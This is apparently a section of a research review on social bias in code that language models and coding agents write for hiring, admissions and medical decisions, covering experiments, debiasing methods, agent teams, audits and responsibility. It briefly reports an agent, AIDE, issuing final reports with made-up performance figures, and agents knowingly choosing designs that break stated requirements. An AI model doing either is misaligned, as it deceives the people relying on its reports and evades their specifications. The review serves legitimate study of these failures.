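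Sun and colleagues tested nine open models with and without reasoning on FairCoder's tasks in hiring, university admissions and medical priority. They added "Let's think step-by-step!" to prompt five ordinary models to reason, and switched reasoning off for comparison in the other four, which reason by default. None of the prompts mentioned fairness. With reasoning, the average bias rate fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but average code quality also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59. The quality score, from 0 to 1, comes from PyLint, which checks Python code for likely errors and poor style without running it.

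| Model | Bias rate, without and with reasoning | Code quality, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.80 → 0.27 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.78 → 0.21 | 0.47 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 → 0.07 | 0.83 → 0.47 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 0.56 → 0.36 | 0.73 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.71 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 → 0.51 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.74 → 0.76 |
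| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.47 → 0.46 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.82 |

(The paper has the two quality figures for Llama 3.1 the wrong way round, judging by its scores on the separate tasks.)

Most of the improvement comes from the first four models, whose code got much worse. Their average bias rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.21, while the average for the other five fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. The detection tool checks for unequal points, so it counts a program that breaks off before scoring anyone as unbiased, and some of the "unbiased" programs may not work. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifted the models' attention to demographic attributes and fairness at the expense of the code, but they didn't test this.

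More reasoning had a similar effect. When Sun and colleagues raised Llama 3.1's reasoning limit from 64 tokens to 2,048, its bias rate fell from 0.56 to 0.35 and its code quality fell from 0.63 to 0.46. Neither figure changed much for Qwen3 8B.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

| | Rabbi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
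| Models | three commercial models and CodeLlama-70B | nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Prompt | think step by step and ensure fairness | think step by step, or the model's default reasoning |
| Tasks | yes-or-no functions, with no example | scoring functions, with an example to follow |
| A program is biased if | paired records get different results | the code gives groups different points |
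| Programs that don't run | left out of the count | included in the count |

The prompt may explain the increase in bias, because only Rabbi and colleagues mentioned fairness. But they never tested "think step by step" without the sentence about fairness, so their data can't show which sentence increased bias. A prompt that mentions bias can also reduce it. Sun and colleagues also tested a step-by-step prompt from Huang and colleagues that tells the model to avoid bias on a list of protected attributes. Across five models, it cut the average bias rate from 0.56 to 0.19.

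There is better evidence that the choice of model matters. Huang and colleagues had earlier tested versions of the two models that got worse in Rabbi and colleagues' study, along with three others. They built up the prompt in stages, so the effect of each addition is visible in the share of functions biased on any attribute:

| Model | No instruction | Avoid bias on listed attributes | + think step by step | + consider which attributes may cause bias, and avoid them |
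|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChat-bison | 17.96% | 31.14% | 31.14% | 33.53% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 42.51% | 35.33% | 49.10% | 38.92% |
| Claude-instant-1 | 60.78% | 59.88% | 53.89% | 35.63% |
| GPT-4 | 59.88% | 36.23% | 40.72% | 32.34% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.05% | 40.42% | 39.82% | 27.54% |

CodeChat-bison's code became more biased with every instruction, and GPT-3.5-turbo's became much more biased when Huang and colleagues added "think step by step". In the other three models, that addition changed the measured bias by six percentage points or less. Instructions that specified what to think about reduced bias more than the general instruction to think step by step.

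The studies also disagree partly because they count broken programs differently. If we exclude the four models whose code quality fell sharply, Sun and colleagues' results show a small average improvement, with one model getting worse, which is much closer to Rabbi and colleagues' mixed results.

The data can't separate the effects of the remaining differences. For instance, reasoning might help on FairCoder's tasks by making models less likely to copy the example function, while SocialBias-Bench has no example to copy. A direct test would give the same models the same tasks with neither sentence, each sentence alone, and both together.

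Rabbi and colleagues suggest more generally that step-by-step reasoning brings out stereotypes the model has already learned. This is a hypothesis, because they examined only the finished programs and not the reasoning. GPT-4-turbo's bias did not rise, which suggests the explanation does not hold for all models.

Findings on bias outside code are also mixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced implicit social bias in some families of models but left other word associations intact. One possible reason is that reasoning brings answers into line with values that developers emphasized in training. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes cases where bias builds up during reasoning, and finds that the length of the reasoning poorly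 predicts how biased the answer will be.

### From the reasoning to the code

Sun and colleagues did examine the reasoning. They had GPT-5.1 label each trace as biased or unbiased, and its labels agreed with human annotators' on 82% of a sample of 216. (*BiasTrace* (2026) takes a more detailed approach outside code, labelling particular behaviours within a trace and linking them to biased conclusions.)

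Biased traces led to biased code much more often than unbiased traces did. In the medical task, 74.3% of the traces were biased, and Sun and colleagues report that these led to biased code "in 56.1% of the cases". This could mean 56.1% of the biased traces or 56.1% of all traces. If it means all traces, about three quarters of the biased traces led to biased code, which fits better with the strong association they describe. If it means only the biased traces, unbiased traces would also have to produce biased code nearly half the time to give the task's average bias rate of 0.54, and a biased trace would be only a weak sign that the code will be biased.

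Unbiased reasoning does not guarantee unbiased code. In one example, a model was asked to write code to evaluate candidates for a computer teacher education programme. Its reasoning included a reminder to be cautious about bias and not to disadvantage certain groups. Its code then gave an extra point to any applicant who was male or whose race was "minority" or "underrepresented". The benchmark's categories for race are White, Black, Asian and Hispanic, so no applicant would match either word. The rule may have been an attempt to help disadvantaged applicants, but only men would receive the extra point.

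Biased reasoning traces and biased code could both come from the same learned stereotypes, so an association between them doesn't prove that one causes the other. A better causal test is to change the trace and see whether the code changes.

### Rewriting the reasoning before the code

Sun and colleagues' method for reducing bias, ProbeDebias, makes this kind of change. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning trace as usual.
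2. A detector adds a fixed sentence to the end: "Note that this reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes."
3. The detector calculates how likely the model would have been to write that sentence itself at that point.
4. If the sentence is unlikely, the trace counts as unbiased and the model's original program stands.
5. If the sentence is likely enough, a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, rewrites the trace. It removes any step that adjusts the decision because of a sensitive attribute, keeps the rest of the argument and shortens it.
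6. The first model receives the new trace in place of its own and writes the program from it.

The detector relies on the idea that the added sentence follows naturally from a biased trace but contradicts an unbiased one. If the sentence has m tokens and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_m, the loss is

ℓ = −(log p₁ + … + log p_m) ÷ m

A probability of 0.5 for every token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. For training, Sun and colleagues convert the loss into a score between 0 and 1:

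s = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(βℓ))

Here β controls how sharply the score falls as the loss rises. With β = 1, the two losses give scores of 0.67 and 0.18. Training pushes the score towards 1 for biased traces and towards 0 for unbiased ones. It changes only a small add-on of about 31 megabytes and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

Sun and colleagues trained the detector on traces from four models and tested it against GPT-5.1's labels on traces from the other five. About 90% of the traces it flagged were labelled biased, and it found about 86% of the traces labelled biased. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 87.76%, compared with 68.86% for a keyword search. These scores measure agreement with GPT-5.1, which disagreed with people on nearly a fifth of the sample.

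On the five test models, ProbeDebias cut the average bias rate by 83.73%, from 0.56 to 0.09, while code quality barely changed (0.77 to 0.76). These are the five models whose code quality held up when they reasoned, so broken programs are unlikely to explain the improvement. With Huang and colleagues' step-by-step prompt, the bias rate was 0.19 and code quality fell to 0.69.

This is good evidence that the reasoning affects the code, but biased content is only part of the explanation. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 Coder, Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-Max shorten the flagged traces without asking it to remove bias. Shortening alone cut the bias rate from 0.58 to 0.30, removing bias alone cut it to 0.27, and doing both cut it to 0.09. Shortening may help because Qwen3-Max drops sensitive attributes when it summarizes, or because a shorter trace contains fewer ideas to turn into rules.

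ProbeDebias reduced bias much less on unfamiliar tasks. Sun and colleagues applied it to 32 tasks from Ling and colleagues, which involve decisions about matters such as housing and public benefits, and attributes such as religion and marital status. The share of biased programs fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%, or 18 fewer programs out of 320, a difference small enough to be chance. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so customers of most commercial models couldn't use it.

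### Instructions that name the attribute

Bui and colleagues tested simpler instructions on nine models. One told the model to avoid biased code, and another prohibited sensitive attributes without listing them. They tried each with and without "think step by step". The table gives the average share of programs that used a given sensitive attribute. The first row is the paper's overall average, which includes a tenth model, GPT-5 Mini. The other rows average the nine models' results.

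| Instruction | Pipelines | Conditional rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 59% |
| Avoid biased code | 90% | 58% |
| Avoid biased code, step by step | 82% | 48% |
| Don't use sensitive attributes | 66% | 47% |
| Don't use sensitive attributes, step by step | 58% | 41% |

A general request to avoid bias had almost no effect, and in Gemma 3 27B's pipelines, use of sensitive attributes rose from 71% to 83%. Step-by-step reasoning helped on average, but even the strongest combination left sensitive attributes in more than half of the pipelines. In one failure, Llama 3.3 70B left out the favourite colour and prime number, explaining that they might not be relevant, but kept race and the column for foreign-born residents. The model chose columns by relevance, although the instruction was about sensitivity.

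Fairness instructions worked far better when they listed the sensitive attributes. An instruction that left them unnamed reduced Llama 3.3 70B's use of these attributes in pipelines to 57%, while one that named race, sex, age and a few others cut it to 4.2%. With the same list, the figure fell to 9.3% for Gemma 3 27B and 2.9% for Qwen2.5 72B. CodeGemma 7B, the smallest model tested, still used the attributes 76% of the time with the list.

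Chen and colleagues' reasoning prompt was more specific. They asked GPT-4o which attributes the task needed and why, and which to avoid if they weren't necessary. They also tried giving it three example functions, with or without reasoning. The last column of the table is for a loop of three agents that wrote, checked and revised each function.

| Task and attribute | No help | Examples | Reasoning | Examples with reasoning | Loop |
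|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, sex | 21% | 15% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Income, sex | 78% | 41% | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| Income, marital status | 93% | 79% | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| Income, age | 99% | 92% | 89% | 6% | 47% |
| Reoffending, sex | 74% | 42% | 21% | 0% | 1% |
| Reoffending, age | 82% | 86% | 82% | 7% | 4% |

Reasoning nearly eliminated rules about sex and marital status from the income functions but had little effect on rules about age. Chen and colleagues suggest that models need more guidance on attributes that people don't always recognize as protected. GPT-4o's reasoning may also have covered age and treated it as necessary, which is defensible when the task is to predict income.

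The examples with reasoning look like the best method, but they gave the model a lot of help. Chen and colleagues chose them separately for each dataset and attribute, from functions that had already passed their bias test. The examples for income and sex answered reworded versions of the same task and explained that sex is a protected attribute. GPT-4o could have copied one of them with small changes, whereas a developer with a new task would have no such answers to supply.

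### Feedback from tests

Models write less biased code when they receive test results for the specific program. Huang and colleagues ran their counterfactual tests on each function, then gave the model a report of the bias they found and an instruction to correct it. With their most detailed prompt alone, between 28% and 39% of functions were biased, depending on the model. Adding the test report reduced this to between 0.3% and 10%.

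The report helped because the models were bad at finding the bias themselves. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to check functions it had written, it detected only 19% of those biased on age and 39% of those biased on gender. Newer models are much better at this, so such a report may help them less.

Ling and colleagues also found that repeated prompting with feedback reduced bias in all four of their models. In Chen and colleagues' loop, one agent writes the function, and a test measures the percentage of people whose result changes with the protected attribute. An auditor agent uses that percentage to decide whether the function is biased. If it is, a third agent revises the function. The loop runs for up to five rounds, and most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

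These experiments use the same kind of test to guide the repairs and to measure their success. That makes sense for removing rules about listed attributes, because the test detects them directly. But it gives the model no feedback about problems the test can't detect.

### A fairer rule or a missing attribute

A model can get a perfect CBS of 0% by not using the protected attribute. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o which attribute was protected before it chose its inputs, its CBS fell to 0% for every attribute they tested, and they report that the model tended to stop using the attribute.

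Deleting a rule that has no justification is an improvement. Removing the age rule from the shortlisting program would let some applicants over 50 onto the list, but the career-gap rule would still affect women's pass rate. None of these experiments measured whether models rely more on career gaps, postcodes or other proxies after being told not to use sex or race.

A ban can also remove information the decision needs. Huang and colleagues' instruction covers education and occupation, so a model that followed it strictly would ignore a nurse's qualifications. They compared ten functions before and after repair and found that three no longer performed the same task, though all ten repairs would count as successes on a bias score. The sample is small, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

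Pass@attribute gives some indication of whether a model has deleted too much, because it also counts the relevant attributes that a program uses. It does not measure how the program weights the attributes. In Rabbi and colleagues' experiment, the step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 66.60% to 62.59%, so the code became more biased and less suited to the task. With ProbeDebias, Pass@attribute rose slightly on the 32 unfamiliar tasks, from 74.1% to 75.5%.

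Code can also get a low bias score while still taking a protected attribute as an input. In two of the three examples that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the protected attribute remained an input but had little or no influence on the result. A function that copied these examples could change some people's results based on that attribute and still count as unbiased under the 10% threshold.

To find out whether a rule has become fairer, researchers would have to run the old and new programs on the same applicants, see who gains and who loses, and check whether each remaining input is justified. Chen and colleagues' reasoning prompt helps with the last step because it makes the model explain why it kept each attribute. For the shortlisting program, the model might defend the career-gap rule, and an employer could reject that defense. The employer would still have to read the code, since the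 teacher-training example shows that a model can write careful reasoning and then a program that doesn't follow it.

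## Coding agents that design whole decision systems

In most of the experiments so far, a model wrote one function or pipeline from a request that listed the available facts about a person. A coding agent can also work out the requirements, find the data, choose a design, and test and revise the code. An employer could ask for "a system that shortlists applicants from our inbox" and get back a working website that lists the selected applicants.

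### More choices, and earlier ones

The table follows an invented project of this kind. Each row gives a choice that the employer's request leaves open.

| Stage | Choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A strong applicant is one who resembles past hires | The system rewards resemblance, whether or not past hires did well |
| Data | Use hiring records from the last five years | Jobs the company filled earlier have no influence |
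| Reading CVs | Six months without a listed job is a career gap, stored as yes or no | Later code can't tell when a gap occurred or how long it lasted |
| Scoring | No career gap earns five points | Some applicants fall below the cutoff |
| Testing | Every test applicant has a complete record | No test covers blank answers |
| Display | The website shows only people who passed | The employer never sees who failed, or why |

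How the agent ‌chooses to read CVs limits its later design choices. If the database records only whether a candidate has a career gap, no scoring rule can treat a gap in 2009 differently from one in 2025. An employer who wanted that distinction would have to get the agent to process all the CVs again, which an employer who sees only a list of names is unlikely to think of.

Stating a requirement doesn't guarantee that a coding agent will follow it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe cases where an agent considers an option that meets a requirement, then chooses one that doesn't, for a reason that doesn't follow from the request. In one task, the agent had to repair a record's failed fields while preserving those that were already correct. It first considered changing only the failed fields, then chose a method that could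 overwrite correct ones, which its reasoning described as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". An agent told to ignore career breaks could similarly decide that this means only parental leave.

Having the agent review its own work helped little. On 113 long programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 44% of the time with no extra review, 46% after several rounds of criticizing and revising its output, and 44% when it checked the output against a list of requirements. Wang and Zhang argue that an agent that has accepted a reason once can easily accept it again. They did not test judgments about people.

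Asking the client questions makes a much bigger difference. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agents got an incomplete request and could question a simulated client only before they started coding. With no questions, GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test in 6% of the tasks. This rose to 49% with questions and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, at 67% with questions.

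The simulated client answered from a complete list of requirements. A real employer has no such list and may never have considered whether career gaps should count. Li and colleagues also told the agents to ask about details such as inputs and outputs. A wrong guess about those details makes the software fail its tests, while a wrong guess about career gaps does not.

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that after an agent has written the code, it is difficult to tell which assumptions came from the developer. Some assumptions may even depend on who the developer is. In Entezami and Endres's experiment, the online shops that models built for women contained less JavaScript than those for men. Nobody seems to have tested whether a shortlisting system would also vary with the person who asks for it.

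### Teams of agents with separate roles

Developers often split a project among several agents, and Rabbi and colleagues tested how this affects bias. They used FlowGen, a framework in which copies of one model play the roles in a software team. A requirements engineer writes down what the program should do, an architect designs it, a developer writes the code and a tester tests it. In the Waterfall version, each agent passes its work to the next. In the Scrum version, all the agents first discuss the task, and an extra agent turns the discussion into a plan.

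Every agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and each team wrote one program for each of the 343 tasks in SocialBias-Bench.

| Team | CBS | Programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential roles | 24.49% | 86% |
| Sprint-style roles | 31.33% | 92% |
| Sequential, with a fairness instruction to every role | 31.06% | 85% |
| Sequential, no tester | 20.78% | 74% |
| Sequential, no architect or tester | 33.07% | 74% |
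| Sequential, no requirements engineer or tester | 36.97% | 62% |
| Developer alone | 35.95% | 97% |

The sequential team scored 11 percentage points higher than the lone developer, which is probably too large a difference to be chance. The paper's summary compares the team with the 60.58% that GPT-3.5-turbo scored outside FlowGen, which makes the improvement look three times as large. The lone developer is the fairer comparison because it worked inside the same framework.

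The requirements engineer and the architect both seem to reduce bias, presumably because they settle which facts matter before any agent writes a condition. The team that lacked only a tester had a CBS of 20.78%. The score rose to 36.97% when Rabbi and colleagues also removed the requirements engineer, and to 33.07% when they removed the architect instead. They attribute most of the reduction in bias to the requirements engineer, but their summary says that removing this role alone raised the CBS to 36.97%, when they had removed the tester as well.

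The CBS counts only programs that ran. The team without a requirements engineer or tester has a higher CBS than the lone developer only because so many of its programs failed to run. Judging by the published percentages, that team wrote about 78 biased programs, and the lone developer wrote about 119. Removing the requirements engineer still increased the number of biased programs, since the team that lacked only a tester wrote about 53.

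The fairness instruction was "You should consider fairness to avoid social bias." Giving it to every role raised the sequential team's CBS from 24.49% to 31.06%. Giving it only to the developer raised the CBS to 30.54%, and giving it only to the tester raised it to 30.93%. It made almost no difference when only the architect or the product manager (apparently another name for the requirements engineer) received it. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that when every role received the instruction, no single agent acted because they all shared the responsibility. This explanation doesn't fit well with the similar increases when only the developer or only the tester received it.

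All these figures come from single runs. The increase from the fairness instruction is about 19 programs, and the difference between the sequential and sprint-style teams is similar, so either could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the instruction didn't help, which agrees with the results for vague fairness prompts to a single model.

Rabbi and colleagues think the sprint-style team did worse because agents that discuss a task together reinforce each other's assumptions. Research on agents in other settings makes this plausible. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that repeated debate gradually suppressed minority views. When agents divided a task by role, later agents could inherit stereotypes from earlier ones and amplify them. But few of the studies examined tools for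 developers, and many of the others were about simulated conversations or political debates.

### A separate agent that checks for bias

Rabbi and colleagues then built a Fairness Monitor Agent, a group of three agents that works inside a small development team. The monitor carries out steps 2, 5 and 6 below, and ordinary agents do the rest.

1. A requirements analyst reads the function's header, data types and short description, and writes a requirements document.
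2. A fairness analyst sorts the attributes into "required" and "restricted". Anything that the description doesn't explicitly require is restricted.
3. A developer writes the function from the document, with the sorted list attached.
4. A reviewer checks that the code is complete and correct, and a repairer fixes any faults.
5. A fairness reviewer compares the code with the list. It reports any restricted attribute that the code uses and any required one that it omits.
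6. A fairness repairer rewrites the whole function, which then goes back to step 4.

The cycle runs for up to three rounds and stops early if the fairness reviewer finds nothing wrong. The agents never receive the results of the counterfactual test, so developers could use the system where no such test exists.

| | Before repair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, any attribute | 48.40% | 27.99% | 21.87% | 16.91% |
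| Age | 27.99% | 13.99% | 9.91% | 3.50% |
| Education | 18.08% | 9.91% | 4.08% | 0.87% |
| Employment status | 22.16% | 18.08% | 16.91% | 16.62% |
| Pass@attribute | 75.80% | 79.30% | 81.63% | 83.97% |

Pass@attribute rose as bias fell, so the repairs did not lower the bias score just by removing inputs from the programs. The fairness reviewer checks for missing attributes as well as forbidden ones.

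The percentages imply that 58 of the 343 programs were still biased after the third round, and that 57 of those 58 had a biased rule about employment status. Rabbi and colleagues explain that the reviewer accepts such a rule because of the same association between employment and income that led the developer to write it. Shared assumptions are likely because every agent runs on GPT-3.5-turbo.

Alternatively, the fairness analyst may have put employment status on the required list, which some benefits tasks would justify. The reviewer would then have had no violation to report.

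The reported 65% reduction depends on the starting point. The developer in this experiment scored 48.40% even though, according to the paper's discussion, it already had the list of restricted attributes. The lone developer in FlowGen scored 35.95% without such a list, and the reduction from that score would be 53%. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that preventing bias early works better than repairing it late, but most of the measured improvement in this experiment came from the repairs. They also ran this system only once, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to newer models, which may write fewer such rules and are probably better at spotting them.

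The sorted list may be the most useful part for an employer, who can see in plain words what will count before any code exists. The list would be hard to draw up for a request as short as "write a function that shortlists applicants", which doesn't explicitly require any attribute. A strict reading would restrict experience and degrees along with career gaps. On any looser reading, the fairness analyst decides what makes a good applicant, so the value judgment is made in the list instead of the code.

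### Agents that build machine learning pipelines

Some agents specialize in machine learning. They take raw data and a plain-language description of the task, try many pipelines, and return the one that predicts best. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested two of these agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, on detecting skin cancer from photographs. They considered a pipeline fair if it worked about equally well on light and dark skin.

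The agents received over 17,000 images labelled with skin tone. Each agent ran 28 times, seven times on each of four instructions. In the plainest instruction, an imaginary dermatologist asked for a model to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Another added "Be fair towards skin tone." A more detailed one asked for the smallest possible gap in AUC between light and dark skin without harming overall performance. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The most detailed instruction also suggested methods, such as giving some groups more weight in training.

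| Instruction | AIDE's code | MLZero's code |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of fairness | never read the skin-tone column | about half the pipelines used skin tone as an input |
| "Be fair" | never read the skin-tone column | used skin tone as an input and reweighted diagnoses, ignoring skin tone |
| Minimize the gap | 3 of 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | much the same, but 2 of 7 reported AUC for each group |
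| Minimize the gap, with suggested methods | all 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 gave skin-tone groups different weights |

More detailed instructions led the agents to write more code about fairness, but the results were no fairer. Richter and colleagues tested the pipelines on 656 separate images, balanced between light and dark skin. Every pipeline had an AUC at least 10 points below that of a panel of dermatologists, and was much less fair than a pipeline that human experts had written and trained on a cleaned version of the same data. For patients with the darkest skin, the agents' AUC was often close to guessing, even when the code gave their images extra weight, which evidently couldn't make up for the model's failure to learn what cancer looks like on dark skin.

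These agents keep whichever pipeline predicts best on held-out data, which may be part of the reason. A fairer pipeline is kept only if it also predicts better overall, and asking for fairness in the request doesn't necessarily change the score that the search maximizes. The human experts, by contrast, chose when to stop training by balancing overall AUC against the gap between groups.

A bug that Richter and colleagues had to fix caused some of AIDE's runs to end without a single pipeline running successfully. AIDE still wrote final reports with made-up performance figures, and a dermatologist who saw only the report would have had no reason to doubt it.

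Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FairAgent*, had more success with an agent built for the purpose. FairAgent suggests which attributes are sensitive, which measure of fairness to use and how to reduce bias, and the user can overrule each suggestion. It then adjusts the model until the gap between groups is close to a limit that the user sets. With a limit of 0.05, the gaps on the Adult census data and a dataset of law students were between 0.04 and 0.06 with all five language models tested. Both datasets are tables of facts about people, which are much easier to work with than photographs, so the comparison with AIDE and MLZero is loose. Still, FairAgent gives the search a numerical target for fairness that a person can see and change.

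AIDE and MLZero ran on OpenAI models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1. No one appears to have published a fairness test of the much stronger agents that developers use now. These newer agents would probably avoid the bug and train better models, which could narrow the gap between skin tones. But an agent that chooses pipelines only by overall accuracy could still return one that works poorly for a small group.

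### Ethical instructions in configuration files

Developers can also give an agent standing instructions in a configuration file, such as AGENTS.md, that it reads when it works on a project. For *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) inspected 25 projects and published six examples of ethical instructions. One is to follow "all guidelines for ethical AI", which gives the agent little to act on. Another is to run a counterfactual test, using names such as John Smith, Lakshmi Patel and Ahmed Hassan, to check whether people with the same qualifications get different outcomes.

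In October 2026, a much larger study, *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), showed how unusual that second example is. The researchers collected 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 public GitHub projects, had two language models look for statements that matched Australia's AI Ethics Principles, and checked samples by hand. They found at least one such statement in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of projects. The study defined ethics broadly, counting statements about keeping passwords out of the code and reporting failed tests honestly.

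| Principle | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% |
| Transparency | 16.0% |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% |
| Fairness | 5.6% |
| Contestability (people can challenge a decision) | 1.2% |

Gao and colleagues read 93 of the fairness files closely, and none mentioned discrimination or bias. The files covered translating a program's text, making the program usable for people with disabilities, and writing for readers who aren't experts. Some fairness files outside the sample may still mention discrimination or bias, but the sample suggests that no more than about 3% of all the fairness files do.

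Most public software projects don't make decisions about people, so this lack of rules is less alarming than it first sounds. A library for drawing charts doesn't need a rule about race. Companies usually keep hiring and lending software private, so the study could not include those files.

Neither study measured whether the instructions affect the code that agents write. The results for vague fairness prompts give little reason to expect a line such as "follow all guidelines for ethical AI" to help. The test with names is more promising because it specifies what to run and what counts as a failure. A developer could also put that test in a hook, a script that runs automatically at a set point, so that running it wouldn't depend on the agent following an instruction. Gao and colleagues recommend hooks for enforcing specific constraints, but hooks, settings and similar files made up only 1.4%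 of the ethics-related files they found.

### Whether anyone is responsible for an unnoticed choice

Suppose an agent builds the shortlisting system, a developer approves it, and the career-gap rule rejects applicants for two years before anybody notices. One could argue that no one is responsible:

1. People are responsible for a choice only if they made it or knew about it.
2. No person made this choice or knew about it.
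3. The agent is software, and software can't be responsible for anything.

Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, describe how an agent that adds a feature also decides how long the program keeps personal data and whether a new screen works for blind users. When a developer approves the change, "nobody may have made these choices deliberately". They connect this with ethical fading, a term from psychology for failing to notice the moral side of a decision. A list of changed lines looks technical, so reviewers ask technical questions about it.

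Philosophers disagree about whether software could ever be responsible, but the argument's weaker point is its assumption that people aren't responsible for what they didn't know. They often are, if they should have known. A driver who reverses without looking and hits a cyclist is to blame, because he should have looked. Even an employer who doesn't know about the career-gap rule can know that a shortlisting system must contain rules, and that those rules will keep some people from getting a job.

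The comparison with the driver works only if the developer could have found the problem by looking. Anyone with basic Python can read a twelve-line function, but a developer who receives thousands of lines from an agent can't examine each one. Cheong and colleagues question whether approving a large change amounts to meaningful control over it. Gao and colleagues refer to the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for cases where the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Of the 95 accountability files Gao and colleagues read, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, and only 15 called for a person to review the result. A developer who formally approves code they can't fully examine has little power to catch a bad rule.

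This is a good defence for the developer, but it doesn't excuse whoever deliberately chose to use the system on job applicants when nobody on the staff could check it. Richter and colleagues worry about a "responsibility gap" for users such as doctors, who can't see the design choices inside a pipeline, but checking a system doesn't always require reading its code. A hospital could test the finished model on labelled photographs of dark skin, and an employer could submit two applications that differ only in a career gap.

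Blame is harder to assign when several parties each did a little less than they should have. The model's developer knew that the model fills gaps in requests, the company that built the agent didn't make it list its assumptions, the employer wrote only one sentence, and the reviewer was in a hurry. Each can blame the others. Gao and colleagues cite research by David Widder and Dawn Nafus on this habit, in which people who build software deal with ethics inside the part they control and treat later harms as someone else's concern. In such a case, each party may deserve only a little of the blame.

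But blame is only one kind of responsibility. Somebody also has to explain the decision to rejected applicants, correct the rule and reconsider their cases. The employer is the obvious candidate, because it can change the system and it benefits from the shortlist. It can owe applicants these things even if it did nothing blameworthy. (Who is legally liable is a separate question.)

To make unnoticed choices rarer, Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams name the kinds of choices an agent must refer to a person, keep changes small enough to read, and have the agent list every choice that the task didn't specify. They also recommend recording which agent and configuration produced each change and who approved it. The advice comes from a review of 33 philosophy papers, and no one has tested it with software teams. Some developers instead tell the agent to remove signs of its involvement. Gao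 and colleagues found this instruction in six of the 15 configuration files in their transparency sample that dealt with crediting AI.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents a coding assistant that keeps design decisions in a record that the programmer can edit. Each decision links to a description of how the code should behave. In such a record, an employer could read and delete an entry like "applicants without a career gap get five points", but only if the assistant had recognized it as a decision.

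Wang and Zhang's results suggest that how people ask for a list of choices matters. Just before the agent wrote code, they told it that the people who wrote the task might revise the description, and asked it to advise those people by reporting where it had decided to handle a requirement differently. They then had it recheck each choice it reported. With this method, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 49.6% of the tasks in one run. It succeeded on 43.4% when they asked directly, without giving it the role of adviser, which was the same as with no intervention.

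Their method reveals departures from stated requirements, but nobody has shown that it would also reveal judgments about people that the request left open. If it does, an employer will find it harder to claim that nobody could have noticed the career-gap rule, because one more question before the agent started coding could have revealed it.

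## Auditing generated decision code and what the law requires

An employer that already has the shortlisting program can still find the career-gap rule by auditing the code. A thorough audit has five steps:

1. List every input, weight, cutoff and default, with a reason for each.
2. Trace which inputs can affect the outcome.
3. Run the program on pairs of records that differ in one respect.
4. Run it on a realistic set of people and compare groups.
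5. Record who approved each choice.

This order saves work because the auditor can use the list to choose which pairs to run, and the person approving the choices can then base the decision on the test results.

### Listing the choices

For the shortlisting program, the list is short:

| Choice | In the program | What the employer would have to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 2 points a year, up to 20 | Why years after the tenth add nothing |
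| Degree | 10 points | Why any degree is worth five years' work |
| No career gap | 5 points | Why a gap matters, however long ago it was |
| Cutoff | 25 points | Why 25 and not 22 |
| No entry for experience or degree | earns nothing | Why nobody asks the applicant |
| No entry for career gap | counts as no gap | Why a blank beats an honest yes |
| Equal scores | keep the order of the original file | Why file order should matter |

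The employer's request contains no reason for any of these choices, and any reasons the model generated afterwards would be justifications for code it had already written.

The career-gap rule is easy to see in this list, but it is harder to see that the rules together shut out every applicant with a gap and no degree. This program is small enough for the auditor to run every case. With 11 values for whole years of experience (0 to 10 or more), two for a degree and two for a gap, there are 44 kinds of applicant. A larger program would have far too many combinations to run. The list also leaves out anything the program ignores, such as work samples.

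### From tracing inputs to proving that one has no effect

Data-flow analysis traces each input through a program to see which results it can affect. Some inputs, such as years of experience, enter a calculation directly, while others only determine which lines run. The shortlisting program never adds the career-gap entry to the score, but it uses that entry to determine whether the applicant gets five points.

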